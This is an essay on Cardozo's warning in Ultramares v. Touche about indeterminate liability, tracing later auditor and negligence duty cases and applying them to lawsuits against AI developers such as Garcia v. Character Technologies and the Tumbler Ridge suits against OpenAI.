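# Cardozo's warning about indeterminate liability and the liability of general-purpose AI developers

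## The 1931 case and Cardozo's reasoning

A careless act can hurt an unknown number of strangers, and courts must then decide to which of them, if any, the careless person owed a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person. A claimant in negligence, the tort (civil wrong) of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, must show duty, breach, causation and damage. Without a duty, a careless person is not liable in negligence, however gross the carelessness or large the claimant's loss.

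In most negligence cases, nobody disputes that the defendant owed a duty of care, as a driver does to other people on the road. Duty becomes contentious when harm spreads further than the defendant could have traced it. The best-known judicial statement of this problem comes from *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a case about an audit. Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to let a lender sue careless auditors in negligence and warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

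The same worry now comes up about artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do a very wide range of tasks, such as drafting a lease, writing software and answering a question about a drug dose. Its developer trains and releases it, and a deployer uses it in a product or a business. The developer cannot list in advance all the uses or all the people they will affect, which is roughly the position Cardozo feared for the auditors.

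The lender in the 1931 case faced two further difficulties. It had no contract with the auditors, and so lacked privity with them. It had also suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property.

### The audit of Fred Stern & Co.

Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber and depended on borrowed money. In January 1924 it hired Touche, Niven & Co., a firm of public accountants, to prepare and certify a balance sheet as of the end of 1923. The accountants had done the same for each of the three previous years. They knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the certified sheet to banks, creditors, stockholders and trading partners. They supplied 32 numbered copies, each to count as an original. Nobody discussed who would see the copies or how many transactions they would be used in.

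The balance sheet put assets at $2,550,671.88 and net worth at $1,070,715.26. The company was in fact insolvent, and people inside it had falsified the books. On Sunday, February 3, during the audit, a junior accountant named Siess finished bringing the general ledger up to date and reached a total of $644,758.17 for December's accounts receivable, the money that customers owed. That day a Stern employee named Romberg added a further $706,843.07 below the total in his own handwriting, all of it from fictitious sales. Siess saw the new item when he came back to work and included it in the total, supposing that it could be verified later. A jury could find that no one ever verified it. Nothing in the journal supported the entry, and the seventeen invoices behind it lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers.

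The auditors had other warnings. They found $303,863.20 of errors in an inventory that the company had valued at $347,219.08, and they learned that Stern had pledged the same accounts to as many as four banks at once. They corrected the inventory and accepted Romberg's explanation of the pledges.

Ultramares Corporation was a factor, a firm that finances merchants against the money their customers owe them. It had never lent to Stern. When Stern asked for loans in March 1924, Ultramares insisted on a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies, and relied on it to make the first of many loans. The last three, totaling $165,000, came in December. Stern was bankrupt by January 2, 1925. Ultramares sued the accountants, and a jury awarded it $187,576.32 for negligence. The trial judge set aside the verdict, and an intermediate court restored it. The accountants then appealed the verdict,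 and Ultramares appealed the dismissal of its second claim, for fraud.

### Why no duty followed

Cardozo sided with the lender on breach. He wrote that the evidence allowed a jury to find the audit negligent, "if duty be assumed." The rest of the negligence ruling is about whether that duty existed. The auditors owed Stern honesty and professional care. They also owed honesty to the creditors and investors who would see the certificate, because they knew that Stern intended to show it to others. Cardozo gave his famous warning about indeterminate liability when he considered whether the auditors owed these outsiders care as well. He added that the hazards of a business on such terms were "so extreme as to enkindle doubt" about the duty.

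The three parts of the warning fit the facts closely. The amount was indeterminate because Stern, not the auditors, decided how much to borrow using the balance sheet. The time was indeterminate because Ultramares was still lending about ten months after the auditors signed it. The class was indeterminate because nobody had mentioned Ultramares to the auditors. The 32 numbered copies did not make the class countable, since a single copy led to a series of loans here and Stern could have shown that copy to someone else the next day.

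A strict rule of privity would have ended the case quickly. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article on the period, recounts that such a rule had for decades barred New Yorkers from suing remote sellers and manufacturers in negligence. But Cardozo himself had departed from it in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916), where he upheld a claim by a man whose new car collapsed when the spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, had not inspected it, and had sold the car to a dealer, who resold it to MacPherson. Buick argued that it owed care only to its immediate buyer, the dealer, though the dealer was almost the only person who could be expected not to use the car.

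Under *MacPherson*, a maker owes a duty of care, regardless of contract, if two conditions are met. The product must be reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if negligently made, and the maker must know that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The danger must be probable, because almost anything can be dangerous in some use if it is defective. Cardozo left open whether makers of component parts owed the final user a duty.

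One passage in MacPherson v. Buick looks odd beside Ultramares, which Cardozo wrote fifteen years later. He reasoned that a builder of scaffolding invites known workmen to use it, while a car manufacturer invites "an indeterminate class," and that the consequences "must be the same." He therefore imposed the duty on the manufacturer even though the class was indeterminate.

Cardozo reconciled the two by contrasting force with words. The manufacturer of a defective car sets a physical force in motion, whereas Ultramares wanted the same liability, he wrote, for "the explosive power resident in words." He did not explain why the difference should matter, but one likely reason is how far the harm spreads. A broken wheel injures the people in or near one car, while a false balance sheet keeps circulating after the first loss, and any number of lenders can rely on it to lend any amount. That reason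 would apply equally to anything else that many people can rely on at once.

Words alone could bring liability, and Cardozo (1922) had written the leading example, *Glanzer v. Shepard*. A seller of beans hired public weighers to weigh 905 bags, told them who the buyers were, and asked them to give the buyers a copy of the result. The buyers paid on the certified weight, found on resale that it was 11,854 pounds too high, and sued the weighers for the $1,261.26 they had overpaid. They won, even though they had no contract with the weighers and their loss was purely economic, because the weighers knew that the buyers' use of the certificate was the "end and aim of the transaction."

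Cardozo thought the Stern audit primarily served the company that ordered it and benefited lenders only incidentally. This is not wholly convincing, because Stern needed credit, the auditors knew it, and 32 certified copies were more than the company needed for its own files. A better ground for distinguishing the cases is that the weighers knew their work concerned a single buyer, cargo and payment. Their mistake about the weight could not cost the buyer more than the price of the shipment.

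Goldberg (2002), in *A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard*, takes a similar view of the two cases, reasoning that the accountants could not be expected to consider the problems of such an ill-defined class when they did the work. Goldberg also points out that a weigher who is liable for errors can build the cost into the fee, or contract out of liability where the law allows. The parties to the bean sale could easily have settled the risk in their contracts. An auditor who does not know how many lenders will rely on the balance sheet, or for how much, has far less information for setting a fee.

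In *Glanzer*, Cardozo had described the weighers as liable for a careless service, the weighing, which merely ended in the words of a certificate. By 1931 the difference between a service and words was no longer enough to tell the cases apart, because the same court had since held the Erie Railroad liable for what Cardozo conceded were "words and nothing more." An importer had asked the railroad where it would store his goods, got the name of the wrong warehouse, and so ended up with insurance that did not cover them. The importer had a definite relation with the speaker, which Ultramares lacked. The contrast between force and words therefore matters less to the opinion's reasoning than its phrasing suggests.

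Physical damage did not guarantee a duty either. In *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*, Cardozo (1928) rejected a claim by the owner of a warehouse that had burned down with its contents. The defendant had contracted with the city to supply water to the fire hydrants. According to the complaint, it was promptly notified of the fire and could have supplied enough pressure, but failed to do so. Cardozo asked whether the company had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had only refused "to become an instrument for good." The water company had at most denied the warehouse owner a benefit, whereas Buick had launched an instrument of harm.

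His second reason was the size of the potential liability. A water company liable in negligence would have to pay "though the whole city is laid low," and he reasoned that nobody would take on such a risk for a trivial reward. Goldberg finds this hard to reconcile with the bean case, where the record had no evidence of what the weighers charged and Cardozo did not mention its absence. Other lawyers criticized *Moch* more harshly. A 1979 opinion in the New York Court of Appeals cited the torts scholar Warren Seavey, who had called the decision a departure from Cardozo's "accustomed method of facing the realities."

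After dealing with the precedents, Cardozo treated the lender's claim as a request to extend the law and gave several reasons for declining. His longest argument concerned fraud. New York courts had long required claimants in deceit to prove more than carelessness. If everyone who could sue a dishonest auditor could also sue a careless one, the two liabilities would be "concentric circles" covering nearly the same ground, and claimants who had lost because they could not prove dishonesty would have needed only to call the wrong negligence. He thought such a large change was for the legislature to make.

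He also saw a conflict in the auditor's job. Explanations that would satisfy a reasonable auditor who answered only to the client might not satisfy one who had an independent duty to investors to be suspicious of that client. And he doubted that the average businessman who received a certificate without paying for it, as one of a multitude, would expect more than honesty. Liability for an "honest blunder" was therefore "bounded by the contract," and the court overturned the verdict, with all the other judges who sat agreeing. Later courts developed tests for when an auditor's link with a lender is close enough to create a duty of care.

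### The fraud claim

The accountants still faced a fraud claim. The trial judge had dismissed it without letting the jury consider it, but in the second half of the opinion Cardozo revived it and ordered a new trial.

In the certificate, the auditors certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts, and gave their opinion that it presented a true view of the company's condition. Someone who claims to know a fact without knowing it commits fraud, even if they believe it is true. Cardozo called this "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none." An opinion can also be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the person giving it cannot have genuinely believed it. Under this approach, negligence alone does not amount to fraud, but a jury may infer fraud from gross negligence.

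The auditors argued in their defence that they had tested a sample of about 200 invoices, but they did not assert that the sample included any of the seventeen suspicious ones. Cardozo accepted sampling as a check on entries made in the ordinary course of business, but not on an entry of $706,843.07 that had nothing in the journal behind it and left doubt about whether the accounts existed at all. A jury might find that the auditors "closed their eyes to the obvious," and the firm would have to answer for what its subordinates did. Eckstein (2008), in *Ross Roundtable on Professional Liability*, records that the accountants' professional body afterwards replaced the word "certify" in audit reports with "examined," to make clear that the auditor was giving an opinion, not a guarantee.

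The fraud claim matters for reading the warning because the people who could sue for fraud were just as numerous and unknown as those who could not sue for negligence. They were the creditors and investors to whom Stern showed the certificate. Cardozo was willing to expose the auditors to all of them for a dishonest certificate, but not for "a thoughtless slip or blunder." The distinction is fairly easy to defend, since a firm can avoid claiming knowledge it lacks, but even a conscientious firm will eventually make a mistake.

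### Indeterminate, numerous and large

The famous sentence is thus a reason to doubt a duty, not the rule of the case. Cardozo phrased it as a conditional and placed it near the start of his discussion of duty, before any of the precedents. If it had been a rule, he would not have needed to discuss fraud or the bean weighers, and both *MacPherson* and his own fraud ruling would have contradicted it.

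Liability is indeterminate when nobody can put bounds on its amount, its duration or the class of claimants at the time the defendant acts. When the auditors signed the balance sheet in February 1924, nobody could have said who would lend in reliance on it, how much they would lend, or how long such lending would continue, even though the jury could state Ultramares's loss to the cent by the time of the trial.

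Cardozo also argued that allowing one claim would let in too many others. This floodgates argument is distinct from his warning about indeterminate liability. In a separate passage, he reasoned that if auditors were liable here, lawyers who certify municipal bonds would be liable to investors, and title companies would be liable to people who buy land at auction. The auction example shows how the two arguments differ. A title company could estimate its exposure quite well, because one tract is sold to one buyer on one day, and the price limits what that buyer can have paid in reliance on the title. Cardozo's objection there was that the ruling would spread to other occupations, and that buyers would get the benefit of a policy without paying the premium.

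Large liability is also different from indeterminate liability. A ferry company that carelessly sinks a full ferry may face ruinous claims from its passengers, but it knew how many people the boat could carry and could have insured for that number. Cardozo conflated size and indeterminacy in *Moch*, where he wrote of both an "indefinite number of potential beneficiaries" and a "crushing burden," although an insurer could in principle have added up the value of the buildings in Rensselaer. In the audit case, the sum at stake was less than a fifth of the net worth that the accountants had certified, and Cardozo's argument did not depend on its size.

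## How later courts applied and limited the rule

Cardozo gave no general test of how close an auditor's link with a lender must be. American courts have since worked out three tests for an auditor's duty to people other than the client, and Ultramares would have won under only one of them. The tests differ mainly in how much the auditor must know beforehand about the person who will rely on the audit.

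### Three tests for auditors

The New York Court of Appeals set out the state's test, known as near-privity, in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985). An auditor owes a duty to an outsider only if the auditor knew that the report would serve a particular purpose, knew that a particular party was meant to rely on it for that purpose, and did something that linked the auditor to that party and showed that the auditor understood the party's reliance.

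The court applied the test to two lenders. Credit Alliance, a finance company, had insisted on audited statements before lending more to a business that later went bankrupt. It alleged that the auditors knew, or should have known, that it was seeing their reports, but it lost because it alleged neither a particular purpose for the audits nor any dealings with the auditors. European American Bank alleged that it had met its borrower's auditors throughout the loan to discuss the value of the borrower's inventory and receivables, and the court let its claim proceed.

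Seven years later, in *Security Pacific Business Credit, Inc. v. Peat Marwick Main & Co*, the New York Court of Appeals held that a single unsolicited phone call from a lender to an auditor was not enough to make the auditor liable to the lender. Otherwise, the court reasoned, every lender would make the call and acquire an insurer for almost nothing. Judge Stewart Hancock, dissenting, called the result "one of the most forbidding legal barriers in the country."

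Ultramares would fail every part of this test. Stern's auditors had no particular purpose or lender in view, and no contact with Ultramares.

The most widely adopted test is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 552, an auditor owes a duty to a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to guide, or knows the client intends to guide. The duty covers only losses in the transaction the auditor had in mind or a substantially similar one. The auditor does not need to know their names. If a client says it wants the audit for a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor took the work on the understanding that only one named bank would see the report, other banks have no claim. A supplier who was going to sell the client goods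 on credit but instead buys a controlling stake in it also has no claim.

The reasoning behind these examples is close to Cardozo's. An auditor's risk changes little if a different bank lends the $50,000, but it changes greatly if twenty investors put in a million dollars each instead. One of the Restatement's illustrations closely resembles the 1931 case. An auditor knows that companies customarily show audited statements to lenders and investors but is not told of any intended use, and a bank then lends and loses its money. The auditor is not liable, so Ultramares would also lose under the Restatement.

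The two tests would have given different results if Stern had told the auditors that it needed the certificate to borrow $165,000 from a factor, without saying which one. Ultramares would then have had a good claim under section 552 but none in New York, whose court declined to adopt the section precisely because it does not require linking conduct. The California Supreme Court pointed out in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) that New York had offered no rationale for that requirement. The wording of section 552 is also imprecise, and William Prosser, who was responsible for drafting it, conceded in 1965 that he was not entirely satisfied with it and invited anyone who could do better to try.

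Ultramares would have won under the reasonable foreseeability test that the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The defendant was the auditor Touche Ross, the successor of the firm that Ultramares had sued. In 1972, Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their catalog showrooms to a retailer, Giant Stores, for Giant's stock. Giant had recorded assets that it did not own and left out much of what it owed, and its stock soon became worthless. The court held that an auditor who puts no limit on the use of its opinion owes care to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the statements from the company for a proper business purpose, if they rely on them for that purpose. Ultramares would have met this test because Stern gave it a certified copy to get a loan, which was a highly foreseeable use.

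### Why most courts rejected foreseeability

The New Jersey rule covered only readers who got the audit report from the company, a limit that was hard to defend. It did not cover a fund manager who got the same report from someone else. The California Supreme Court objected that such a reader is no less foreseeable, and that the auditor has no control over whom the company gives copies to. It suspected that the New Jersey judges had not fully applied their own principle because they shared Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability.

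The California case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Its auditors approved accounts for 1982 that showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million, and delivered 100 copies of their opinion. According to the investors' expert, the company had lost more than $3 million. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded them about $4.3 million for negligence.

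The court reversed the award. It reasoned that the client writes the accounts, controls most of the information and decides who sees the report. Because the client is usually bankrupt by the time of the lawsuit, the court said, the auditor faces liability for the whole loss even though its fault is at most secondary. The court also noted that people invest for many reasons. These investors had hoped for quick profits from a fast-growing company, and the court doubted that news of a $3 million loss would have kept them from investing at all. It added that lenders and investors can protect themselves by contract, and that auditors might respond to wider liability by avoiding young companies instead of doing better audits. It adopted section 552 for negligent misstatement and allowed only the client to sue the auditor for ordinary negligence.

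Much of this argument is about proportion rather than indeterminacy. The court objected to multibillion-dollar liability "distinctly out of proportion" to an auditor's fault, which would be a fair complaint even if the auditor had known the figure in advance. Its defense of section 552 is closer to Cardozo's point. An auditor who knows what transaction the report is for can estimate the exposure and charge for it, limit it or turn the work down. Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, replied that auditors do know what their reports are for, and that the legislature could act if liability made audits scarce.

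Massachusetts followed California in *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), which the casebook chapter *Economic Harm* reprints. Nycal had bought about 35 percent of a company for $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own stock, after reading an annual report that contained KPMG's audit. The company later went bankrupt. KPMG had first heard of the purchase months after publishing the audit, only a few days before the deal closed. The court rejected a foreseeability test because the client controls where the report goes, and it quoted Cardozo's warning. It also rejected New York's linking requirement, which had no counterpart in its own earlier cases. It read section 552 to make liability depend on what the auditor actually knew when the audit came out. Nycal objected that this would reward auditors for not asking questions, and the court answered that willful ignorance would not excuse them.

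By then New Jersey had abandoned most of its rule. A statute of March 17, 1995, which NJCPA's *The Privity Law* reproduces, replaced foreseeability with a much narrower duty. The state's courts had to decide how narrow in a case where a jury awarded $31.8 million to Cast Art, a company that had merged with another business in reliance on KPMG's audits. According to Riker Danzig, a law firm that represented accounting societies in the case, an intermediate court ruled in 2010 that knowledge acquired at any point in the auditor's work for the client could satisfy the statute. The state's supreme court reversed in 2012. Gibbons Law Alert reports that the court read the statute as an attempt to "restore the concept of privity" and limit the effect of the 1983 decision.

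### Would lenders pay for the protection?

The New Jersey Supreme Court based its case for foreseeability on predictions that auditors who had to pay for careless work would supervise it more closely, and that they would insure against the remaining losses and pass the premiums on to clients and, through them, to shareholders and customers. It thought fears that liability would ruin auditors were exaggerated, since auditors were already liable to buyers in public offerings under federal securities law and had apparently been able to insure. Claimants would also still have to prove that they relied on the audit and that it caused their loss. The accounting firm had predicted catastrophic premiums but produced no data to support the prediction.

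Supporters of a wider duty also lacked data. The California judges remarked that nobody had shown them evidence that such a duty would improve audits. Siliciano (1988), in *Negligent Accounting and the Limits of Instrumental Tort Reform*, concluded that a convincing case for abandoning privity had not yet been made and might never be, given how complicated the analysis would have to be.

After a bankruptcy, a lender will naturally want the auditor to pay. Goldberg (1988), who later reexamined the bean case, asked in *Accountable Accountants* whether lenders would choose this protection before anyone had lost money, knowing that auditors must recover its cost through their fees. Lenders who wanted it could buy it. An auditor could offer a guarantee to anyone who accepted its terms, or a lender could make the borrower post a bond that paid out if the audit proved negligent. Goldberg observed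 that nobody had successfully marketed such a guarantee in the half century after the 1931 ruling, and inferred that it was not worth its price.

The likely reason is that a guarantee tied to the auditor's negligence is expensive to enforce, because each claim needs a lawsuit over the quality of the audit. Even careful auditors have to pay to defend themselves. One insurer reported spending five times as much on defense as on compensation, although Goldberg distrusted the figure. Lenders can protect themselves more cheaply by taking collateral, getting guarantees that pay whatever the cause of default, and spreading their money over many loans. Goldberg found it "bizarre" that accounting firms should spread risks for banks and insurance companies. Auditors would still have a reason to be careful, because clients pay for an auditor's good name, and a record of missed frauds damages it. He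 wanted to abolish even Cardozo's exceptions, since an auditor and a lender in close contact are best placed to write a contract.

William Bishop, an English writer on law and economics, had defended a more moderate position in 1980. The producer of a piece of information may be able to charge only one of the many people who benefit from it. If it must still compensate everyone an error harms, it may stop producing the information. Bishop thought that in that case courts should make the producer liable only to a limited class, which is roughly what section 552 does. Goldberg replied that auditors do get paid for the wider benefit, because a trusted certificate lets the client borrow more cheaply.

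Goldberg's argument is strong on the facts of Ultramares, because a lender that could insist on a certified balance sheet could also have insisted on a letter addressed to itself. The inference from the lack of a market for guarantees is weaker. Guarantees may be unavailable because insurers cannot tell good small audit firms from bad ones, a difficulty Goldberg acknowledged, or because lenders underestimate the risk.

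The argument changes when the victim could not have bargained, and Goldberg's own example is a botched will. The client is dead by the time the mistake comes to light, and the intended beneficiary was never a party to the arrangement. Clients learn almost nothing from experience about the quality of a lawyer's wills, because only the last one takes effect. Goldberg would hold the lawyer liable and expects malpractice insurers to discipline bad lawyers by raising their premiums. The lawyer also knows roughly how much the estate is worth and who might claim, so the liability is bounded.

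He made a similar distinction for physical injury. A bank can weigh a possible loss in dollars and diversify against it, but a person injured by a defective product usually knows little about the risk and cannot diversify against physical injury. The two New Jersey arguments are much stronger for such a person. If neither a contract nor concern for reputation makes the defendant careful, a lawsuit may be the only thing that does, and without compensation the victim bears the loss alone. Deterrence still requires that the defendant could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

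### Indeterminate liability in Canada and Australia

Courts outside the United States have defined more exactly what the warning covers. In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada separated the indeterminacy in Cardozo's sentence into indeterminacy of value, of time and of claimants. The majority stressed that indeterminacy depends on the liability's character, not its amount.

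Livent was a Toronto theater company whose founders had falsified its accounts. The defendant, its auditor Deloitte, was again a descendant of Touche, Niven & Co. In August 1997 Deloitte found irregularities but did not resign. It helped with a press release and a letter that Livent used to raise money, and later approved Livent's 1997 accounts. The company collapsed in 1998, and its receiver sued Deloitte on Livent's behalf. The trial judge awarded Livent C$84.75 million.

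The Supreme Court voted four to three to cut the award to about C$40.4 million. Because the auditors had given the fundraising help so that Livent could attract investors, not so that its shareholders could supervise the managers, they were not liable for losses that better supervision would have prevented in those months. The annual audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the managers, so Livent could recover the later losses. The majority expected that indeterminacy would rarely remain a problem once a court had tied the duty to the purpose of the defendant's work.

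The claimant in *Livent* was one known client, and an annual audit is normally superseded after a year. The value of the claim was harder to predict, because the loss depended on how much money the company later spent. It is not clear that Deloitte could have estimated C$40 million in advance any better than Stern's auditors could have estimated Ultramares's loans. The dissenting judges would have rejected the whole claim.

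*Perre v. Apand* (1999), in the High Court of Australia, shows that a defendant can sometimes estimate its liability to strangers. Apand supplied a farm in South Australia with seed potatoes that carried bacterial wilt. The Perres grew potatoes nearby and sold them profitably in Western Australia. Their crop was healthy, but they lost that market because Western Australia imposed a five-year ban on potatoes grown within 20 kilometers of an outbreak. Their loss was purely economic and they had no contract with Apand, but the court held that Apand owed them a duty of care.

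Justice Michael McHugh explained that indeterminacy depends on what the defendant knew or should have known about the number of claimants and the nature of their claims, not on how many or how large the claims are. Apand knew of the ban and could have counted the growers within 20 kilometers of the farm who exported to Western Australia. In a larger potato district, its liability would have been far greater but no more indeterminate. McHugh also gave weight to the growers' vulnerability, since they could do little to protect themselves against someone else's seed. All seven judges wrote separately and did not agree on a single test for duty, so the decision is a less clear precedent than McHugh's reasoning alone suggests.

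### A blackout and a handgun

New York courts have also rejected claims for bodily injury because of the worry about unlimited liability. On July 13, 1977, a failure of Consolidated Edison's system blacked out most of New York City. Julius Strauss, 77, lived in an apartment building with an electric water pump. On the second day he went to fetch water from the basement and fell on the dark stairs. He sued the landlord and the utility. Earlier litigation had established that the utility was grossly negligent.

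In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court dismissed Strauss's claim against the utility, Consolidated Edison. He had a contract with the company for electricity in his own apartment, but he fell in a common area, where the landlord was the customer. The court accepted that his injury was foreseeable but used the contract to keep liability within manageable limits. It reasoned that if it allowed claims by tenants injured in common areas, it would have no principled way to refuse claims by their guests or anyone else in a darkened building.

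The line is easy to apply but hard to justify. If Strauss had fallen in his own kitchen, the lack of a contract would not have barred his claim. Judge Bernard Meyer, dissenting, objected that the majority had merely assumed that wider liability would be crushing. He would have made the utility prove it, and wanted the court to consider how far the company could spread the cost through insurance and its rates. The liability was also not especially indeterminate by the Australian standard, since the blackout lasted about a day and the utility knew the area it served. The court was troubled mostly by the number of people in that area. Goldberg's remedy was also unavailable, because a tenant cannot realistically negotiate with a monopoly utility over the lighting on the basement stairs.

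In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the chain between defendant and victim also included criminals. Relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers in federal court, as did Stephen Fox, who had survived a shooting with a permanent disability. They argued that the manufacturers had distributed their guns so carelessly that many reached an illegal market. The jury found fifteen manufacturers negligent but awarded damages only to Fox and his mother, about $4 million in all. Nobody had recovered the gun that injured Fox, so responsibility was divided among three manufacturers according to their market shares.

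The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law recognized such a duty, and the judges unanimously said no. They noted that the potential claimants included thousands of victims of gun violence. A gun typically passed from the manufacturer to a licensed distributor, then to a dealer and one or more buyers before it reached a criminal. The claimants had not shown that different marketing would have kept guns from the people who shot them. The judges wanted firmer evidence that the manufacturers were a direct link in the chain of events leading to the shootings and could realistically have prevented them.

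The main criticism of *Hamilton* is that the court's reasons for finding no duty concern breach and causation, which a jury normally decides on the evidence. By ruling on duty instead, the court closed off similar claims that might have had better evidence. Jack Weinstein, the trial judge, had found a duty because the manufacturers dealt continually with their distributors and could have set conditions on how those distributors sold guns. The number of victims is also a poor reason by itself to deny a duty, since gun deaths are common enough for an insurer to forecast. The missing connection between a particular manufacturer's carelessness and a particular shooting is a much better reason, and the ruling left room for cases that establish that connection. The court indicated that a manufacturer might owe a duty if it knew or had reason to know that a particular distributor was supplying the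 illegal market and kept selling to that distributor anyway.

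## Bodily injury and misuse of general-purpose AI

New York's decisions in *Strauss* and *Hamilton* were exceptions to the normal rule that someone who carelessly creates a danger of physical injury owes a duty of care to everyone foreseeably endangered, however many people that is. MacPherson won his case against Buick even though Buick could not have known who would ride in its cars. People physically harmed by AI therefore start from a better position than Ultramares did, but they face two other obstacles. A chatbot works through words, which Cardozo contrasted with physical force, and the person who does the harm is often a user rather than the developer.

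### A teenager's suicide

Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies, for wrongful death and on several other grounds. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court for central Florida refused to dismiss the case on that basis, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She let nearly all the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward.

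A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the company had been careless or whether the chatbot had caused the death. To assess whether the company owed a duty of care, she applied Florida's rule that anyone whose conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others must take reasonable care. The rule does not require the defendant to know who is at risk. Garcia had alleged that releasing the chatbot to the public created such a risk, which was enough to support a duty at this stage.

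The ruling is only a limited guide for general-purpose models. Character Technologies ran the app itself and dealt directly with its users, and each claim would concern an injury to one of those users. A developer has much less contact with the people its model affects when thousands of other businesses build that model into their products.

Conway's treatment of speech was more controversial. She was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to dialogue from video game characters, but she thought they had not explained what made it expressive. She relied on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that only shows users what it predicts they will like. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition cautioned in *In early ruling, federal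 judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* that the judge had not necessarily decided whether the conversations were protected. The defense was not clear enough to end the case. According to Legal Reader, Conway also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

She allowed Garcia to pursue product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or to give them more control over indecent content, but not over the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This distinction is useful because a company can design an age check once and apply it to every user. A duty to get every sentence right would be much harder to bound, because a company cannot review in advance everything a chatbot might write.

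### Search results, books and advisers

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, proposed a more cautious approach to duty in her 2023 essay *Negligent AI Speech*. She observed that careless speech has always existed on a very large scale, but that with AI, much of it comes from a few companies with enough money to be attractive defendants, rather than from the billions of separate people who produce it on the internet.

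Bambauer's analysis depends on the relationship between the user and the system. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary of the essay, *Negligent AI Speech*, gives the example of a person who falls ill because ChatGPT wrongly described a poisonous mushroom as safe. If courts see the user and ChatGPT as strangers, who have little reason to trust each other about health, the claim will probably fail, as most negligence claims over mistaken books and social media posts do. Doctors and financial advisers do owe their clients a duty, and a similar duty might come to apply to specialized medical or legal AI products. Bambauer concluded that courts should probably begin by presuming that AI output is like Google search results or mass media. She did not think the existing rules were ideal, because they might impose too much liability, too little, or both at once,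 depending on the analogy a court chose.

The mushroom example has a close precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, just as a search engine mostly directs people to pages that others wrote. An AI developer is in a different position because its own system composes the answer.

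Bambauer responded to the Florida ruling the next day in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She rejected the idea that output stops being speech because it gives listeners what they want. A superhero film is still speech even if Disney makes it only to please paying audiences. She found it hard to think of anything more expressive than words that answer the questions a listener has chosen to ask. But she approved of limiting the product claims to defects in the app, and pointed out that Conway herself had referred to "expressions" within the app.

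Bambauer's argument about speech is persuasive, but it weakens the presumption about duty. Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same words, a chatbot answers one person's question about their own symptoms or plans, and can adjust its answer to what they said an hour earlier. This makes its output more obviously expressive, but also more like a professional's advice than an encyclopedia page. The same general-purpose model may give one user a recipe and act as another's therapist. A court that followed Bambauer would therefore do better to examine how the company presented the system and how the user relied on it than to assign the model one status for every conversation.

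### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

The person who died in the Florida case was a user, but the victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had no such link to OpenAI, which they are suing. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. She had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned her account months earlier. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that she got around the ban by opening a second account.

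The lawsuits concern what OpenAI knew and did when it closed the first account in June 2025, after its safety system had flagged conversations about gun violence. The claimants say that two OpenAI employees looked into the account, concluded that Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and could seriously injure someone, and recommended that the company alert the authorities in Canada. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leadership rejected the recommendation, as reported in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

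McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 suits in federal court in California, where OpenAI is based. The claimants include survivors, victims' families and the school district. In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The claimants replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death might let some families recover little more than funeral costs. On November 18, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

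The law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, so the claimants need an exception. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

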